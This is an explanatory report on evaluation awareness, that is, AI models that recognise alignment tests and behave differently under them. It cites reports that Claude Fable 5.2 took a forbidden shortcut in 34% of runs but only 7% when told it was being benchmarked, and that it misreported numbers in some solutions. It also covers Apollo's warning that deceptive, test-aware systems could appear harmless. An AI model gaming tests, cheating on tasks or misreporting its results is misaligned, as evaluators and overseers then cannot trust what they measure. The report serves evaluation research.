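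The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness that they might be in a test to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

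A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers separately analysed whether the models tended to distinguish tests from real use and whether they were able to. Neither analysis measures how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour.

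There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal state. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

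*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether Claude models behave differently when told they are being tested. In it, peralice gave the models a task that they could complete by a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the usual rate by a factor of almost five. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results, which peralice calls tentative, are about cheating rather than deception, though Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in some of its solutions.

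Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognize tests could look harmless until people start using it. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Suppose an agent passes 300 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them. If it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect one, only the other 12 trials are evidence about ordinary use. Passing 12 trials is compatible with a deception rate as high as 22%.

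Testing can be easier if the agent's planner reads only a few fields of a record, such as the offers made so far for a bicycle, because it cannot respond to signs of a test that are outside those fields. An evaluator can feed it records from real sales, and it will choose the same prices as it did for the real buyers. But the language model that turns those prices into sentences still reads the conversation and may detect that the buyer is not real.
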